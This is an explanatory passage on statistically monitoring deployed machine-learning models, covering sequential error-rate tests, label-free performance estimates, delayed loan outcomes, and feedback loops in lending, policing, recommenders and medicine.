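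A time-uniform lower bound on the error rate can stay valid however often it is checked, and betting shows why. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses a test in which an imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets that the error rate is above some level ε. Each case multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(z − ε), where z is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the stake. If the error rate is ε or lower, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the money ever reaches £40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. Whenever the money reaches £40, that is therefore strong evidence that the error rate is above ε. The bound can be read as the lowest error rate that such bets have not yet ruled out.

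Suppose the true error rate has been 15% since monitoring began. The best stake against a level of 11.9% multiplies the money by 1.26 after each error and by 0.965 after each correct estimate. The money grows by about 0.4% per check and reaches £40 after roughly 870 checks, or just over four weeks. If the true rate is 13%, reaching £40 takes about 6,800 checks, or 34 weeks. A real test takes longer because nobody knows the best stake in advance.

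Much of that wait is due to using Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes the losses are as spread out as possible. An exact binomial calculation on the same 5,000 checks gives an upper bound of 8.8% and an alarm level of 10.8%. The gambler would then detect a 13% error rate after about 1,550 checks, or eight weeks. Podkopaev and Ramdas also detected harm sooner when they used bounds that adapt to the observed spread.

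Because the test measures loss directly, it can avoid raising an alarm over harmless drift. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on handwritten digits and then distorted the images in several ways. They set the test to tolerate a rise of up to ten percentage points in the error rate. Only moving the digits within the image consistently raised an alarm, though a person would arguably consider this the least serious distortion.

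### Detecting a change that comes late

The running risk averages over all checks since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent failure. Suppose the error rate stays at 8% for the first 10,000 checks, about a year's worth, and then jumps to 15%. The average does not reach 11.9% until staff have made another 12,700 checks, which takes 64 weeks, and the lower bound reaches that level even later.

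Betting can have the same problem. If the gambler keeps making the bets described above during a quiet period with an 8% error rate, the money shrinks by about 1.4% per check. After 1,000 checks almost nothing is left, and it then takes 3,400 checks at a 15% error rate to get back to £1. Timans and colleagues note that using only recent cases makes a test react faster but makes false alarms more likely, because the test uses less evidence.

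Changepoint methods look for the moment when a change happened. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe an approach that starts a new test at every time step, keeps all the tests running, and raises an alarm when any of them does. The test that started just after the change includes no good results from before it to offset the bad ones that follow.

The restarts weaken the guarantee. With enough new tests, one will eventually raise a false alarm, so the lender can only control how often this happens. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps. At 5%, the average could be as short as 20 weeks. To guarantee an average of at least ten years, the lender would need to set δ to 1 in 520. Its gambler would then have to reach £520 instead of £40, which takes about 70% more data.

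*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) compares two estimates of performance, one working forwards from the first case and the other backwards from the latest. The method signals a change when their confidence intervals no longer overlap. With forward estimates alone, the delay in detecting a change grows roughly with the square root of the time before it. Adding the backward estimate removes this dependence, provided there were enough early cases to establish what was normal. Halving the size of the change still makes the delay about four times as long.

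Outcomes can change without a model becoming worse at telling cases apart. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) monitors models that predict which borrowers will repay their US mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, so the predicted probabilities are too low even if the model still ranks borrowers well. Xu therefore tests the ranking separately. If 300 of 20,000 borrowers repay early in a month, the test takes that total as given and checks only whether those 300 were the borrowers with high scores.

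The distinction matters because AUC, the usual measure of ranking, varies a lot even when the link between scores and repayment stays the same. Xu simulated outcomes for a model retrained every year, keeping that link fixed. The simulations reproduced 78% of the month-to-month variance in AUC from 2004 to 2015 and 70% from 2016 to 2025, though with wide margins of error. A team that investigated every dip in AUC would mostly be investigating noise and changes in the mix of loans.

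Xu also ran a restarting test on a model left unchanged since 2015. The test signalled a weaker link in April 2018, while a test that started in 2016 and checked the link against a fixed minimum never raised an alarm. Although the restarting test guarantees an average of only 20 months before a false alarm, it raised an alarm in about 2% of runs when Xu simulated the full period of almost ten years with no change in the link. The signal was therefore probably real.

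### Using one model to check another

Staff check only 200 of the 3,200 statements each week. The lender could run a second AI model on all of them and count how often its results differ from the first model's. This would cost little to run, but the second model makes mistakes too, and a difference doesn't show which model is wrong.

Prediction-powered risk monitoring, which Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, propose, uses the staff checks to correct the second model's count. For each period, the estimate is

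error rate = η × D(unchecked) + E(checked) − η × D(checked)

where D is the share of cases on which the two models disagree, E is the share that staff found to be wrong, and η sets how much weight the second model gets.

Suppose η is 1. The models disagree on 11% of the 3,000 unchecked statements and 13% of the 200 checked ones, and staff find errors in 10% of the checked ones. The estimated error rate is 11% + 10% − 13% = 8%. The higher disagreement rate among the checked statements suggests that staff drew an unusually difficult sample by chance.

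The estimate is right on average, however bad the second model is. If that model wrongly disputes an extra 5% of all statements, both disagreement rates rise by five points and the error cancels out. A bad second model therefore slows detection but doesn't weaken the false-alarm guarantee, which is the same as for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. In practice, the checked cases must come from the same population as the unchecked ones, so staff cannot pick out suspicious-looking statements to check. The lender must also set η from earlier weeks' data.

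The second model helps more when its disagreements more closely match the errors that staff find. With the best choice of η, the 200 checks give as precise an estimate as 500 checks alone would if the correlation is 0.8, but only as precise as about 260 if it is 0.5. Some of this gain is lost because the confidence bound has to allow for the fact that the combined estimate can take a wider range of values than an ordinary error rate.

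In experiments, the gains were modest. Zhang and colleagues gave their monitor one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. As they added noise to images, the error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for true labels alone.

They also monitored a small language model that answered questions, with larger models supplying substitute answers. Harder questions began to arrive at step 200, and the average error rate rose above the permitted level at step 280.

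| Source of substitute answers | Average step of alarm | Steps after the limit was passed |
|---|---|---|
| None (true labels only) | About 530 | About 250 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 509 | 229 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 498 | 218 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 477 | 197 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 472 | 192 |
| GPT-4.1 | 450 | 170 |

The best model shortened the delay by about a third. The weakest helped only because the method adjusted η as it ran. With η fixed at 1, the weakest model's alarm came at step 528, hardly earlier than with no substitute answers. The hard questions were ones that another Qwen model had answered wrongly, so the Qwen models in the table may have made the same mistakes. A lender whose two models come from one supplier could have the same problem. In most of these experiments the researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen all the delays.

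Models now commonly grade the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. The grader scores each step, and the operator may stop the agent when a score looks bad. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) point out that such scores do not guarantee a limit on how often this would stop a run that was going to succeed. They collect a few hundred runs with known final results and turn the grader's scores into a running measure of evidence that a run will fail. They then record the highest value this measure reaches in each successful run and set the alarm threshold so that few successful runs would cross it. To be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, the operator needs at least 59 successful runs to set the threshold.

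That guarantee holds only while new runs resemble the ones in the sample. If the agent gets a new kind of task, the grader may start giving good work low scores, and a threshold set before the change cannot correct for that. Zhang and colleagues' method handles this better because it keeps collecting true labels.

Human checks can deteriorate as well. In the chest X-ray study, Luis and colleagues asked staff at two hospital trusts to accept or reject AI findings in ten sessions over three months. At one trust, staff agreed with the AI more over time, even though the cases were a random sample and the suppliers did not update the software. The researchers take this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. The lender's staff should therefore work out each income before they see the AI's figure. Otherwise the measured error rate could fall only because they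 have stopped checking.

### Estimating performance without outcomes

Some methods use no new labels. The simplest relies on the model's probabilities. If a model gives each of 100 borrowers a 6% chance of default and its probabilities are accurate, about six will default. The lender can therefore estimate the default rate a year early by averaging this month's predictions. The open-source library NannyML offers a method of this kind, called confidence-based performance estimation.

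The method can work under covariate shift. In the first section's example, the average prediction correctly rises to 7.6% as more borrowers with variable incomes arrive. Under concept drift, the average prediction stays at 6% while actual defaults reach 9%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that the method typically overestimates performance under concept drift, when an accurate estimate matters most.

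Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict where the main model will make large errors. The second model doesn't need to be accurate as long as it can separate most bad cases from good ones. Suppose it flags 10% of statements in the reference period, and staff find that 3% of all statements were wrongly flagged. Later it flags 20%. If at most 3% of all statements are still wrongly flagged, the main model must be making large errors on at least 17%.

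The method depends on this condition, which held fairly well in tests on four datasets, including applications for home-equity credit. The share of flags that were false was below 20% in the reference data and almost always below 25% afterwards, though it sometimes reached 40%. But the researchers created the shifts by leaving some groups out of the training data and then bringing them back. The main model performed poorly on those groups from the start, so the second model could learn to recognise them.

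Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, use the main model's own uncertainty instead of a second model. Their assumption is weaker, since it allows false flags to increase as long as the method misses at least as many real errors. They designed the method for models that keep adjusting to new data, and on such models it followed the true error rate closely. When images became extremely noisy, it raised an alarm within 25 steps. The assumption failed for a fixed model, which may help explain why the method never raised an alarm in Zhang and colleagues' image test, where the model was also fixed. Amoukou and colleagues' assumption also failed when Schirmer and colleagues applied it to plain error rates.

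Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking their assumption requires labels from the new data. A lender that has those labels could use them to correct the estimate directly, as Zhang and colleagues do.

No label-free method can detect pure concept drift, because it computes everything from the inputs, whose distribution has not changed. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gives an example with survey data on mental health. When the simulated relationship between inputs and outcomes changed, statistical tests on the three most important inputs detected no drift. A monitor that received outcomes without delay detected the fall in performance soon after it began. With realistic delays of months or years, the monitor did not detect the fall before the simulation ended.

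### What a year's delay costs the lender

Suppose the lender makes 5,000 loans a month, and the same concept drift suddenly raises its overall default rate from 6% to 9%. Each month's loans now lead to 150 extra defaults. The lender must wait a year for full 12-month results on the first affected loans. By then it has made 60,000 loans, which will lead to 1,800 extra defaults.

After that, the lender still needs enough results to be sure. With a 6% default rate on 5,000 reference loans and a tolerance of one percentage point, the exact calculation sets the alarm level at 7.7%. Even with the best stake, the betting test needs about 3,300 loans to distinguish a default rate of 9% from that level. This lender makes that many loans in less than three weeks, but one that makes 500 a month would take six and a half months.

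Using each result as soon as it arrives shortens the wait. According to *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), late labels do not invalidate a sequential test as long as the delay is unrelated to the outcome. Loans do not meet this condition, because a borrower can default after about four months but the lender cannot record a success until month 12. After six months, every completed result is a default, and a test that used results as they arrived would quickly raise a false alarm.

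The lender can avoid this by comparing loans of the same age. If a quarter of first-year defaults normally happen by month six, 1.5% of reference loans would have defaulted by then, rising to 2.25% after the change. The alarm level in the table is lower in the same proportion. Comparing loans at six months halves the wait for results, but the lender needs more loans to measure the rate because fewer will have defaulted.

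| | Default within 12 months | Default within 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before and after the change | 6% and 9% | 1.5% and 2.25% |
| Loans needed for an alarm | About 3,300 | About 13,900 |
| Time to alarm at 5,000 loans a month | About 13 months | About 9 months |
| Time to alarm at 500 loans a month | About 19 months | About 34 months |

The larger lender gains four months and avoids almost 600 extra defaults, but the smaller one would do better to wait for the 12-month results. The comparison also makes the six-month measure look better than it is, because 5,000 reference loans give a less precise estimate of a 1.5% rate than of a 6% one.

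Late instalments could give the smaller lender a signal within a few months, but a fault at a payment company could make thousands of people late without reducing their ability to pay. An early check on instalments would also miss a borrower who pays on time in month two but loses their job in month nine. No early indicator covers declined applicants, and *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) warns that simple performance estimates become invalid when a model's own decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees.

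An early warning can still justify checking the data, looking at which borrowers are falling behind, or pausing an increase in lending. To learn how much to trust such warnings, the lender can store each early estimate of the default rate and compare it with the actual rate a year later. The lender gets only one new comparison a month, and most months will contain no serious change to detect.

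## How feedback loops form and grow

A lender judges its model by repayment records that its own decisions help to create. The resulting feedback loops can affect who applies, what credit files contain, who gets a loan and whether borrowers can afford to repay.

### Five places where a loop can close

Pagan and colleagues checked their classification of feedback loops against 24 earlier papers. They sort loops by which part of the decision cycle a decision changes. For the lender, the five types might look like this:

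| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Where the loop closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies | People with variable incomes hear that the lender turns them down, and stop applying | When the next group of people applies |
| Individual | A person's real circumstances | A declined applicant takes a dearer loan elsewhere and can afford less afterwards | In the applicant's finances, before they apply again |
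| Feature | The recorded inputs | A borrower repays a loan, which raises their credit score | When the lender next records their inputs |
| Model | The data available for training | The lender has repayment records only for people it approved | When the lender retrains the model |
| Outcome | Whether the borrower repays | A higher interest rate pushes a borrower into default | At repayment, once the lender uses the result for training |

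The difference between the individual and feature loops matters when people respond to a system on purpose. An applicant who opens several credit lines to improve their score is no better able to repay, while a student who studies harder to meet a published admission standard becomes better qualified. Pagan and colleagues call both responses adversarial, but a college would presumably want to discourage only those that make applicants look better qualified without making them so.

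One decision can start several feedback loops. Declining an applicant may worsen their finances, discourage them from applying again and leave a gap in the lender's training data.

### Selective outcomes

A lender's outcome data are selective because it has no repayment records for people it declines. Employers likewise see only the work of people they hire, and parole boards learn about reoffending only among prisoners they release.

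When a lender sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it approves, it can keep overestimating the risk of those it rejects. In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 applicants would each have an 8% default rate, so both should pass the lender's original 12% rule. By chance, the model's first estimate is too low for one group and too high for the other.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
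| True default rate | 8% | 8% |
| Model's first estimate | 5% | 13% |
| Loans made | 1,000 | 0 |
| Defaults recorded | 80 | None |
| Estimate after retraining | 8% | 13% |

The lender expected 50 defaults in the first group and got 80, so it corrects that estimate. It has no records that could correct its estimate for the other group. After retraining, every prediction it can check is right, so a monitor comparing predicted with actual defaults shows no problem, even though the lender keeps turning away people it should approve.

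Pagan and colleagues simulated a similar problem with a website that learned only from users to whom it recommended a particular item. Its predictions soon became accurate for the group that was more interested in the item, but took much longer for the other group. They improved at all only because errors in the data occasionally led the site to recommend the item to people it would normally have passed over. A lender could make such exceptions deliberately by approving a few declined applicants at random.

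### Patrols that follow their own records

Records can also determine where an organisation looks next. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols, and the crimes that those patrols find become new records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, represent this process with an urn of coloured balls. In the simplest version, a city has one officer and two areas, A and B:

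1. The urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B.
2. Each day, the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and send the officer to the area of that colour.
3. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.
4. The next day's draw uses the new mix of balls.

In the urn model, the more balls an area has, the more often officers patrol it, and those patrols add more balls for that area. An area that the officer does not visit adds no balls that day, however much crime it has.

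Two areas with the same crime rate should each get half the patrols, but in the urn model the long-run split is random and follows a beta distribution set by the starting number of balls of each colour. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely. With ten of each, A's long-run share will be between about 29% and 71% in 95% of cases. The starting records and early luck determine the split, and further patrolling does not correct it.

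If crime rates differ at all between two areas, the model eventually sends every patrol to the area with more crime. Ensign and colleagues give the example of a patrol that has a 10% chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B. B should get 52% of patrols in proportion to its crime, but the model ends up giving it 100%.

The proof doesn't establish how fast this happens, and with rates this close the process is very slow. Starting from equal numbers of balls, the police would typically have to record about 30 billion crimes before A's share fell from a half to a tenth. In any real police force, chance differences in the early records would affect A's share far more than this long-run trend.

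A feedback loop grows faster when the difference between areas is larger. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, starting with 609 and 379 balls to match police records. For the true crime rates, they used estimates of daily drug offences based on public-health data, 3.69 and 2.82. At those rates, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share moved towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days. Each ball also had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate software that drops old records. The results were similar without this.

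Police also learn of crimes from residents, whose reports do not depend on patrols. The researchers stress that these reports weaken the loop without removing it. When they gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the first area's share still settled slightly too high, at about 60% by their formula instead of the correct 57%.

The researchers then simulated a year of patrols using the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial policing program. Patrol shares varied widely across 300 runs and did not settle at the correct level.

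Their correction is to discard records from an area in proportion to how often patrols go there. Suppose two areas have equal crime, but 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B. A then produces nine times as many records. If the police discard 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, they keep the same number from each, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. With this correction, the urn model's estimates moved towards the correct shares, and PredPol's results varied around them. The police can apply the correction without changing the software.

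A related method keeps every record but gives less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas. Neither method can help with the second group of loan applicants above, because the lender has no records from them to keep or reweight.

The urn model rests on some doubtful assumptions. Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols discover crimes, and residents report them, at rates that match the true amount of crime. They acknowledge evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime, and say their correction may fail if the assumption is wrong. In the model, policing also has no effect on crime. Pagan and colleagues describe an alternative in which incidents rise where nobody inspects and fall in proportion to inspection. Heavy patrols would then leave fewer crimes to record, which would counteract the runaway effect.

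The model is also too simple to describe many other systems. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) notes that it uses only past rates in each area, whereas a medical model uses each patient's characteristics. The paper concludes that the model's solutions do not apply to healthcare.

### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a more general theory of retraining on data that a model has influenced. Standard machine learning assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution. In their theory the distribution depends on the model, so they write it as D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Retraining then chooses the parameters that work best on the data produced under the current model:

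θ(next) = the value of θ′ that minimises the average loss ℓ(z; θ′) over cases z from D(θ)

If retraining gives back the same model, that model is performatively stable.

A model with a single number shows what can happen. Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate. The lender charges more when it expects more defaults, and each percentage point in its estimate causes e additional points of default. Every year it sets its estimate to the default rate it has just observed, so

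new estimate = 10 + e × old estimate

The value of e determines what happens next:

| Estimate (%) | e = 0.5 | e = 1.1 | e = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 round | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After 2 rounds | 15 | 21 | 5 |
| After 3 rounds | 17.5 | 33.1 | 7.5 |
| After 4 rounds | 18.8 | 46.4 | 6.3 |
| Long run | 20 | Grows without limit | 6.7 |

Each change is e times the previous one. When e is 0.5, the changes shrink and the estimate settles at 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. When e is 1.1, the changes grow. A real default rate cannot exceed 100%, so the growth would eventually stop, but only after doing serious damage. A negative e means that predictions help prevent defaults, perhaps because the lender offers payment holidays to borrowers who seem at risk. The estimate then swings up and down before it settles.

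For models with many parameters, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The three terms have precise meanings:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. When the parameters change by some amount, the distribution moves by at most ε times that amount. The theory measures this movement by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that cases would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
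- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, or the least amount by which it curves upwards around its minimum. A large γ means that the data pin down the best parameters firmly.
- β is the joint smoothness of the loss, which limits how fast its slope can change when the parameters or the data change. A small β means that a shift in the data has little effect on the slope.

Retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining leads to the same stable model from any starting point. In the one-number example, with half the squared error as the loss, γ and β both equal 1 and ε is the absolute value of e, so the condition is that e lies between −1 and 1.

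Retraining can fail to converge if any part of the condition does not hold. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the estimate is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. With retraining, the estimate alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists. Approval rules with a sharp cut-off can create similar jumps, because a tiny change in a score can decide whether someone gets a loan.

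Choosing at random among several models can solve this problem. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes Farina and Perdomo's method for computing an approximately stable mixture of models, with no restriction on how the data change in response to the models. But Adam and colleagues argue that clinicians would not accept random choice, because two similar patients could get different predictions.

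The condition is also hard to apply to a real system, because an organisation can choose its loss function but rarely knows ε. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which is false if a recession begins between two rounds of retraining. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records, but they used a formula to simulate how applicants would respond to the model, so the test cannot show how strongly real applicants respond.

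### Stable loops with bad results

A loop can settle and still do harm. In the example with e = 0.5, the lender ends up predicting a default rate of 20%, and 20% of borrowers default, so retraining changes nothing. But half of those defaults happen only because of the higher interest rate. A monitor that checks predictions against outcomes would raise no alarm.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from a performatively optimal one, which has the lowest error once its own influence is included. When ε is small, the two are close. But the optimal model is not necessarily better for the people it affects, as a version of their biased-coin example shows. Suppose the coin's chance of landing heads is 60% plus a fifth of the predicted chance. The stable prediction is 75%, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. A prediction of 83% has a lower average squared error, 0.183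 compared with 0.188, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. Exaggerating reduces the error because it makes the coin more predictable. By the same logic, a lender that cared only about accuracy might benefit from pushing risky borrowers closer to certain default.

Engineers call a loop positive if it amplifies changes and negative if it dampens them. Other writers use the words to mean good and bad effects, so Pagan and colleagues prefer to ask whether a system settles, and whether it settles in a desirable state.

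In one simulation of a platform with 1,000 users, people left if the system did not recommend a particular item to them. New users were more likely to come from whichever group was larger at the time. A group that was less interested in the item shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps, then stayed at about that size.

In another simulation, the feedback loop corrected the system's initial underestimate of one group's interest in the item. The system's recommendations produced new, accurate records of what people clicked on, and the bias disappeared over 50,000 steps. An organisation that finds a feedback loop therefore still has to work out whether the loop is increasing or reducing bias.

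### Recommender systems in simulation and in the field

Recommender systems suggest products, songs or posts, and learn from what people then choose. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulated an online shop based on the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people. It ran seven recommenders for 24 simulated months and retrained them every month. In each run, shoppers accepted recommendations at a fixed rate between 0% and 100%, and a formula determined their other choices.

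When shoppers accepted more recommendations, each person spread their purchases more evenly across product categories. But for most recommenders, purchases across the whole shop became concentrated in fewer categories, and a measure of overall diversity fell by up to 28%. A shop that looked only at individual customers would miss this concentration.

Feedback can make shoppers more or less similar to one another, depending on the recommender. Similarity rose by as much as 110% with LightGCN, which ended up recommending only the 20 most popular categories, and fell by up to 33% with NeuMF, the most accurate system.

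The simulation does not show how much of this is due to retraining, because the researchers did not vary how often they retrained the recommender. Accepting more recommendations also changes purchases directly, even if the recommender never learns from them. When shoppers accepted 80% of recommendations, similarity kept rising from month to month under LightGCN, which is the clearest sign of a growing loop, but stayed flat under NeuMF.

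Field experiments support part of this picture. Barlacchi and colleagues cite work by Lee and Hosanagar on a real retail platform, where recommendations increased the variety of each person's purchases but reduced variety overall. Other research they cite, however, found that recommendations narrowed individual choice, including on Spotify. Field experiments tend to be short, so they are better at showing how people respond to recommendations than how those responses build up over many rounds of retraining.

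Researchers seldom test remedies for bias over many rounds. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a remedy in a live system or over several simulated rounds. They also cite a survey in which 115 of 127 studies used past data without updating the model.

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) explains that the mechanism behind a bias keeps operating after a one-off correction and can bring the bias back. People who make content also respond by moving towards whatever attracts engagement, such as sensational posts, so a platform that corrects its rankings today could face a different supply of posts in a few months.

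### How errors grow through retraining in medicine

Adam and colleagues simulated a hospital that retrains a model on outcomes the model has influenced. They used the records of 31,269 intensive-care patients, about 10% of whom died, and trained models to predict death. In the simulation, a model sometimes wrongly predicts that a patient will die. If the clinician trusts the prediction, the patient receives palliative care instead of treatment and dies. The hospital then records the prediction as correct and retrains the model on it.

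An invented example shows how the error can grow with each retraining. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 patients would survive with treatment, and the hospital sets the model's threshold so that it wrongly flags 20% of survivors. The model flags 180 of them, clinicians trust every flag, and all 180 die. The hospital records only 720 survivors. It then retrains the model and resets the threshold to flag 20% of recorded survivors. The new model flags the same kinds of patient as before, plus 20% of the remaining 720, so it flags 324 of the next 900 patients who would survive with treatment. The true false-positive rate has risen from 20% to 36%, and after another round it reaches 49%.

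In one simulation, Adam and colleagues started with a false-positive rate of 20% and updated the model about 50 times. The rate kept rising while AUC stayed roughly constant, because the model ranked patients in almost the same order even as it flagged more of them. A hospital that monitored only AUC would have missed the rise in false positives.

The retraining method made a large difference. False positives rose fastest when each update used only the newest data, and more slowly when updates also included the original training data, whose labels the model had not affected. Refitting on the past year alone was among the worst methods, although earlier research had recommended it for adapting to a new record system. In another simulation, a model trained on 1996 and 1997 data and never updated did worse than a regularly updated one when there was no feedback, but better when there was. Scepticism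 among clinicians also weakened the loop considerably.

This study uses real patient records but simulated feedback. Its assumption that every trusted false alarm leads to death is extreme, so the results show how errors could grow but not how fast they grow in actual hospitals.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This could slow the feedback loop, but it leaves less data to learn from, and hospitals would have to record which decisions relied on a prediction.

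### Accurate predictions that do harm

A model's predictions can also do harm without any retraining. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict who will survive for six months and treats only patients with a good outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they no longer receive treatment. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who would benefit most.

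With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| Six-month survival | Fast-growing tumour | Slow-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| With radiotherapy | 40% | 60% |
| Without radiotherapy | 20% | 60% |
| Before the model, when everyone was treated | 40% | 60% |
| After the model | 20% | 60% |

If the two groups are the same size, the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before because the hospital has widened the difference between the two groups.

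A model can also appear less accurate because doctors act on its predictions. If they give effective drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those people have one. To interpret a change in AUC, a hospital needs to know whether the predicted outcome is good or bad and whom it treated before introducing the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in the setting they study, a model whose probabilities are correct both before and after its introduction cannot have changed any patient's chances. In the table, a prediction of 40% survival for fast-growing tumours could remain correct only if withdrawing treatment made no difference to survival.

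These results come from theory and simulation. The proofs assume the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the model uses a single yes-or-no characteristic. In the simulations, harmful cases also occurred with ordinary treatment effects, and AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. Doctors do make decisions of this kind. For example, the Manchester score exists partly to spare lung cancer patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. The example shows that such harm is possible, but it is not evidence that the score has caused any.

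Such decisions also hide the evidence that could correct them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that denies ECMO, a treatment that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. If ECMO improves enough to help some of these patients, the hospital will not find out, because it never gives them the treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that a prediction can fulfil itself even when it does not change the outcome. Some patients would have died even with treatment, and in the records their deaths look the same as deaths that treatment would have prevented.

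The lender could face the same uncertainty after helping borrowers. Suppose it offers payment holidays to borrowers with a predicted default rate of 10%, and only 6% default. The payment holidays may have worked, the economy may have improved, or the model may have been wrong from the start. The lender cannot tell which from the repayment log alone, because every borrower in the group received the same offer.

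## Telling feedback apart from outside change

Suppose the lender had offered payment holidays to a randomly chosen half of the borrowers with a predicted default rate of 10%. Both halves faced the same economy and were scored by the same model, so apart from chance, only the offer could explain a difference in their default rates. If 6% of the borrowers with the offer defaulted and 10% of the others did, the holidays prevented defaults. If 6% of both groups defaulted, the low default rate had some other cause.

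A drift alarm compares an earlier period with a later one, and the lender's rules, the economy and the competition may all have changed in between. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* tried two standard drift detectors on simulated data in which predictions changed who arrived next. ADWIN, which monitors the inputs, detected all but the weakest feedback from a simple model, but it raises the same alarm for outside change. DDM, which monitors the error rate, never detected the feedback, because such feedback can make errors less frequent.

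The lender also cannot measure the effect of the interest rate on defaults by comparing the borrowers it charged more with those it charged less. Suppose 15% of the first group default and 3% of the second. The model put them in different groups because it expected them to differ, so a gap would appear even if the interest rate had no effect. A more accurate model makes this comparison more misleading because, as Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) point out in *Actions Have Consequences*, a classifier's purpose is to make its groups as different as possible.

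### Assigning predictions at random

In Gower-Winter and Krempl's test, the organisation flips a coin to choose one of two predictions for each case, so the prediction doesn't depend on the case's characteristics. It acts on the prediction as usual, records the outcome, and compares the two groups' outcome rates with a chi-square test. The lender would charge borrowers either the higher or the ordinary interest rate at random, then compare the default rates of the two groups.

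If a and b are the two outcome rates, the number of cases needed in each group is

N = χ² × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

where χ² is the test's threshold, 3.84 for a 5% false-alarm rate. With default rates of 10% and 15%, the sum is 0.25 and the difference is 0.05, so N = 3.84 × 0.4375 / 0.005, or about 336.

Gower-Winter and Krempl present this as the estimated minimum for detecting an effect, but it is too small for a reliable test. They derive it by setting the statistic for an average sample equal to the threshold. About half of real samples will fall below that threshold, so a lender with 336 borrowers in each group would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires nearly 690 borrowers per group.

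| Default at the ordinary and higher rates | Cases per group from the formula | Cases per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | About 100 | About 200 |
| 10% and 15% | About 336 | About 690 |
| 10% and 12% | About 1,880 | About 3,840 |
| 10% and 11% | About 7,220 | About 14,750 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times the sample. For any given sample size, some pairs of outcome rates are too close to tell apart, and Gower-Winter and Krempl call these "regions of indistinguishability". With 1,000 borrowers in each group and a 10% default rate at the ordinary interest rate, the lender would probably miss any increase of less than about three percentage points. An increase too small to detect could still matter, since one extra percentage point among 30,000 borrowers a year is 300 more defaults.

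The researchers found no dataset built to study the effect of predictions on outcomes, so they used the Open Bandits data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website. For some visitors, the site had randomly chosen where on the page to show each recommended item. The researchers treated left and right positions as the two predictions and clicks as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014), but the researchers found no effect in the women's section (p = 0.87).

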